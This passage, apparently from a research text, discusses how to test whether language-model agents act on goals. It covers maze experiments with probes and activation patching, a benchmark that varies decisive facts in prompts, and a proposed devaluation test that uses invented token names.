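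Silencing could also damage the agent. Suppose it makes the toy agent, which prefers A and B to waiting, choose at random. The probability of choosing A falls from 0.47 to 0.33, which might look like restored sensitivity to devaluation. A choice test that devalues each outcome in turn would detect this. Silencing an unrelated pathway of similar size in another copy would be a further check.

Comparing silent with stated devaluation could show how much of an agent's response comes from the wording. An agent that stops pursuing an outcome only when told it has been devalued might be reacting to the message, or it might not have noticed the silent change. A consumption test would help distinguish these explanations.

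### Maps and plans decoded from a language model

Internal evidence could help when behaviour fits several explanations. In the maze study mentioned earlier, Arghal and colleagues tried to separate what GPT-OSS-20B could do from what it was trying to do. The model saw the whole maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities and ten mazes for each combination of size and density. The model attempted each maze ten times.

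The share of its moves that were on a shortest path fell from 100% in mazes without internal walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the errors did not come from a preference for a particular direction.

The researchers built a second maze with a useless key as a distraction, which they placed on one of two equally short paths. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

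Arghal and colleagues suggest that training text had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door, even though these mazes had no door. Replacing "key" with an invented name and removing that explanation would show how much the word and the explanation each matter.

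To estimate how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a probe on its internal activity to predict the contents of each square. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the map decoded by the probe, which is consistent with the model pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map.

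This is a useful way to separate ability from goal-directedness, but the figure needs a baseline. Several moves can be optimal at once, so some wrong moves will fit a faulty map by chance. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other mazes would show how often that happens. Overall, the model's moves matched the real maze slightly better than the decoded maps, so the maps must lack some information the model used.

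Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The probe got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and in 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a maze often repeats its last direction. A probe given only the maze and the first move would be a better comparison.

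### From decoding to intervention

As with the Sokoban probes, decoding shows that a network contains information but not that it uses the information to choose. *Represented but Not Used* (Aghzal, 2026) found that language-model agents encoded how good their prospects were without reliably acting on it. Shifting a model's activity along the direction a probe used to read this value had limited effect on behaviour. Shifting it along a different direction, based on how activity naturally changed with value, raised the reward of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in a simulated online shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

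The same could happen in a devaluation test. After learning that X is worthless, an agent might clearly represent X's lower worth but keep choosing A because its choice does not use that representation. A probe would then confirm that the devaluation had worked, much as a consumption test does for a rat, but would not show whether the choice of A depended on X's worth.

An intervention can test that link. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of small mazes that required different moves, and replaced some of its internal activity in one maze with activity from the other. In 456 runs where they did this at a single layer, the model never changed its move. The move did change when they replaced the activity at every layer, either over the text of the maze or just before the model gave its answer. In 144 control runs where both mazes called for the same move, the move stayed the same.

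The model may still use the decoded map despite the failures at single layers, because other layers may carry the same information. The successful replacement over the maze's text is also weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing all the activity produced by that text is close to showing the model the other maze, and the model's behaviour had already shown that its moves depend on the maze.

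To test devaluation, an experimenter would alter the network's representation of X's worth and see whether the agent gives up A. Altering its representation of Y's worth should reduce B instead. An arbitrary change of the same size should reduce neither. The untrained probes in Bush and colleagues' experiments served a similar purpose.

Researchers also have to repeat such tests for each model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) define planning in text generation as choosing a later word in advance and then producing words that lead to it. They developed causal criteria for detecting planning and applied them to Gemma-2-2B. The model improvised on a poetry task where researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, and it switched between planning and improvising on programming tasks.

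### Changing the fact that should decide the action

If an experimenter cannot see inside a model, the prompt is the only place to intervene. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tests whether an agent's action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when only an irrelevant cue does. The agent chooses from six codes, such as "choose option A", "defer" or "veto". Before each run, the scoring program fixes the correct code, which the prompt does not label as the answer. In simplified form, the score is

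P(action is correct | decisive fact changed) − P(action changes | only an irrelevant cue changed).

An agent that changes its action after every message does badly because the score subtracts the rate at which it reacts to irrelevant changes. An agent that is correct after 95% of decisive changes but also reacts to 40% of irrelevant ones scores 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

The main benchmark had 57,816 scored records from seven sets of events. In each set, an agent with access to structured information about its reasons, memory and constraints scored higher than one that lacked this information and chose more randomly. Another experiment, with 20 kinds of task, removed different parts of the prompt. The table gives the share of correct actions, with 120 runs for each model and condition.

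| Information in the prompt | gpt-5.4-mini | qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only the decisive field | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only how often each action is usually correct | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Only the surrounding context | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| A decisive field from another event | 0.008 | 0.017 |

In the last condition, gpt-5.4-mini followed the mismatched field in 95.8% of runs and qwen3-max in 53.3%. A model can therefore respond strongly to text that looks decisive even when the text belongs to a different situation.

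The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the decisive field contained the code for the correct action. The agents could follow that field without working out what it implied. A devaluation test should give the agent the worth of X without mentioning A, so that the agent has to connect the two. Jia makes no claim about how the models reach their choices internally.

In one small experiment, Jia padded the prompts to equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in 90% of runs with the decisive information and 32.5% without it, so a difference in length could not explain the gap. In a larger comparison of four models, removing the targeted information lowered accuracy by only 0.041 on average. When Jia removed it more thoroughly from the prompts of Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. Leaving an outcome's old value elsewhere in the prompt could likewise weaken a devaluation.

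### A devaluation test in the prompt

Suppose a language-model agent can use a north press, which produces velk tokens, or a south press, which produces dorn tokens. Each token is worth 8 points. The agent can also earn 4 points by resting. Murn tokens are worth 8 points too, but neither press produces them. The names are invented, and the experimenter randomly assigns them to the presses in each run.

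The opening text gives the values once. The agent then uses each press 15 times in an order the experimenter sets, and its log records the tokens without mentioning points. The experimenter saves the conversation, makes copies and adds a different sentence to each:

| Condition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Velk devalued | Velk tokens are now worth 0 points each. |
| Dorn devalued | Dorn tokens are now worth 0 points each. |
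| Irrelevant devaluation | Murn tokens are now worth 0 points each. |
| Sham edit | Velk tokens are now worth 8 points each. |

Half of the sham copies mention dorn tokens instead. The experimenter checks that all the sentences are the same length in the units the model reads, and records only the first choice after the sentence.

Three hypothetical agents follow the softmax rule with β = 0.5 per point, which gives the same probabilities as the toy agent. The first uses the current worth of the tokens. The second is less willing to use either press after any mention of "0 points", as if each press had lost 4.8 points. The third avoids the press whose token the sentence names, as if that token were worthless. The table shows how often each agent chooses the north press.

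| Sentence | Uses the tokens' worth | Works less after "0 points" | Avoids the named token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velk worth 0 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Dorn worth 0 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Murn worth 0 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Velk worth 8 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The measure D, which compares the two devaluations, is −8 for both the first and the third agent, and only the sham edit distinguishes them. The irrelevant devaluation shows that the second agent reacts to the words "0 points" rather than to the tokens it can earn. The experimenter cannot use any of these sentences to identify an agent that interprets a devaluation as a request to stop. To do that, the experimenter should also run a version in which the north press produces a second token that keeps its value.

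Each sentence needs several paraphrases, such as "The depot no longer pays for velk tokens", with a matching sham and irrelevant version of each. Suppose eight wordings with 50 conversations per condition give an average D of −5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0 between wordings. The standard error is 2.0/√8 = 0.71, and the 95% confidence interval is about −6.9 to −3.5. Treating every conversation as independent would make the estimate look more precise, but the result would apply only to those eight wordings.

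The opening text should not tell the agent to earn as many points as possible unless its usual instructions do. Otherwise, a change of press may show only that the agent follows that instruction. If the agent learned the presses through reward training, the experimenter should also test a copy that is given a written account of that training, and ask separate copies which token each press produces.

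With an open model, the experimenter can use the same prompts to test the agent's internal activity. The sentences "Velk tokens are now worth 0 points each" and "Velk tokens are now worth 8 points each" differ only in the number. The experimenter can run both, copy the activity at the number from the first run into the second, and measure how often the agent still chooses the north press. The copying should start with groups of layers, since changes to single layers had no effect in the maze study. As a control, the experimenter can copy the activity at the "0" in the murn sentence into a murn sentence with "8". If the velk copy makes the agent choose the north press less often and the murn copy does not, the choice depends on the represented worth of the token that the press produces.
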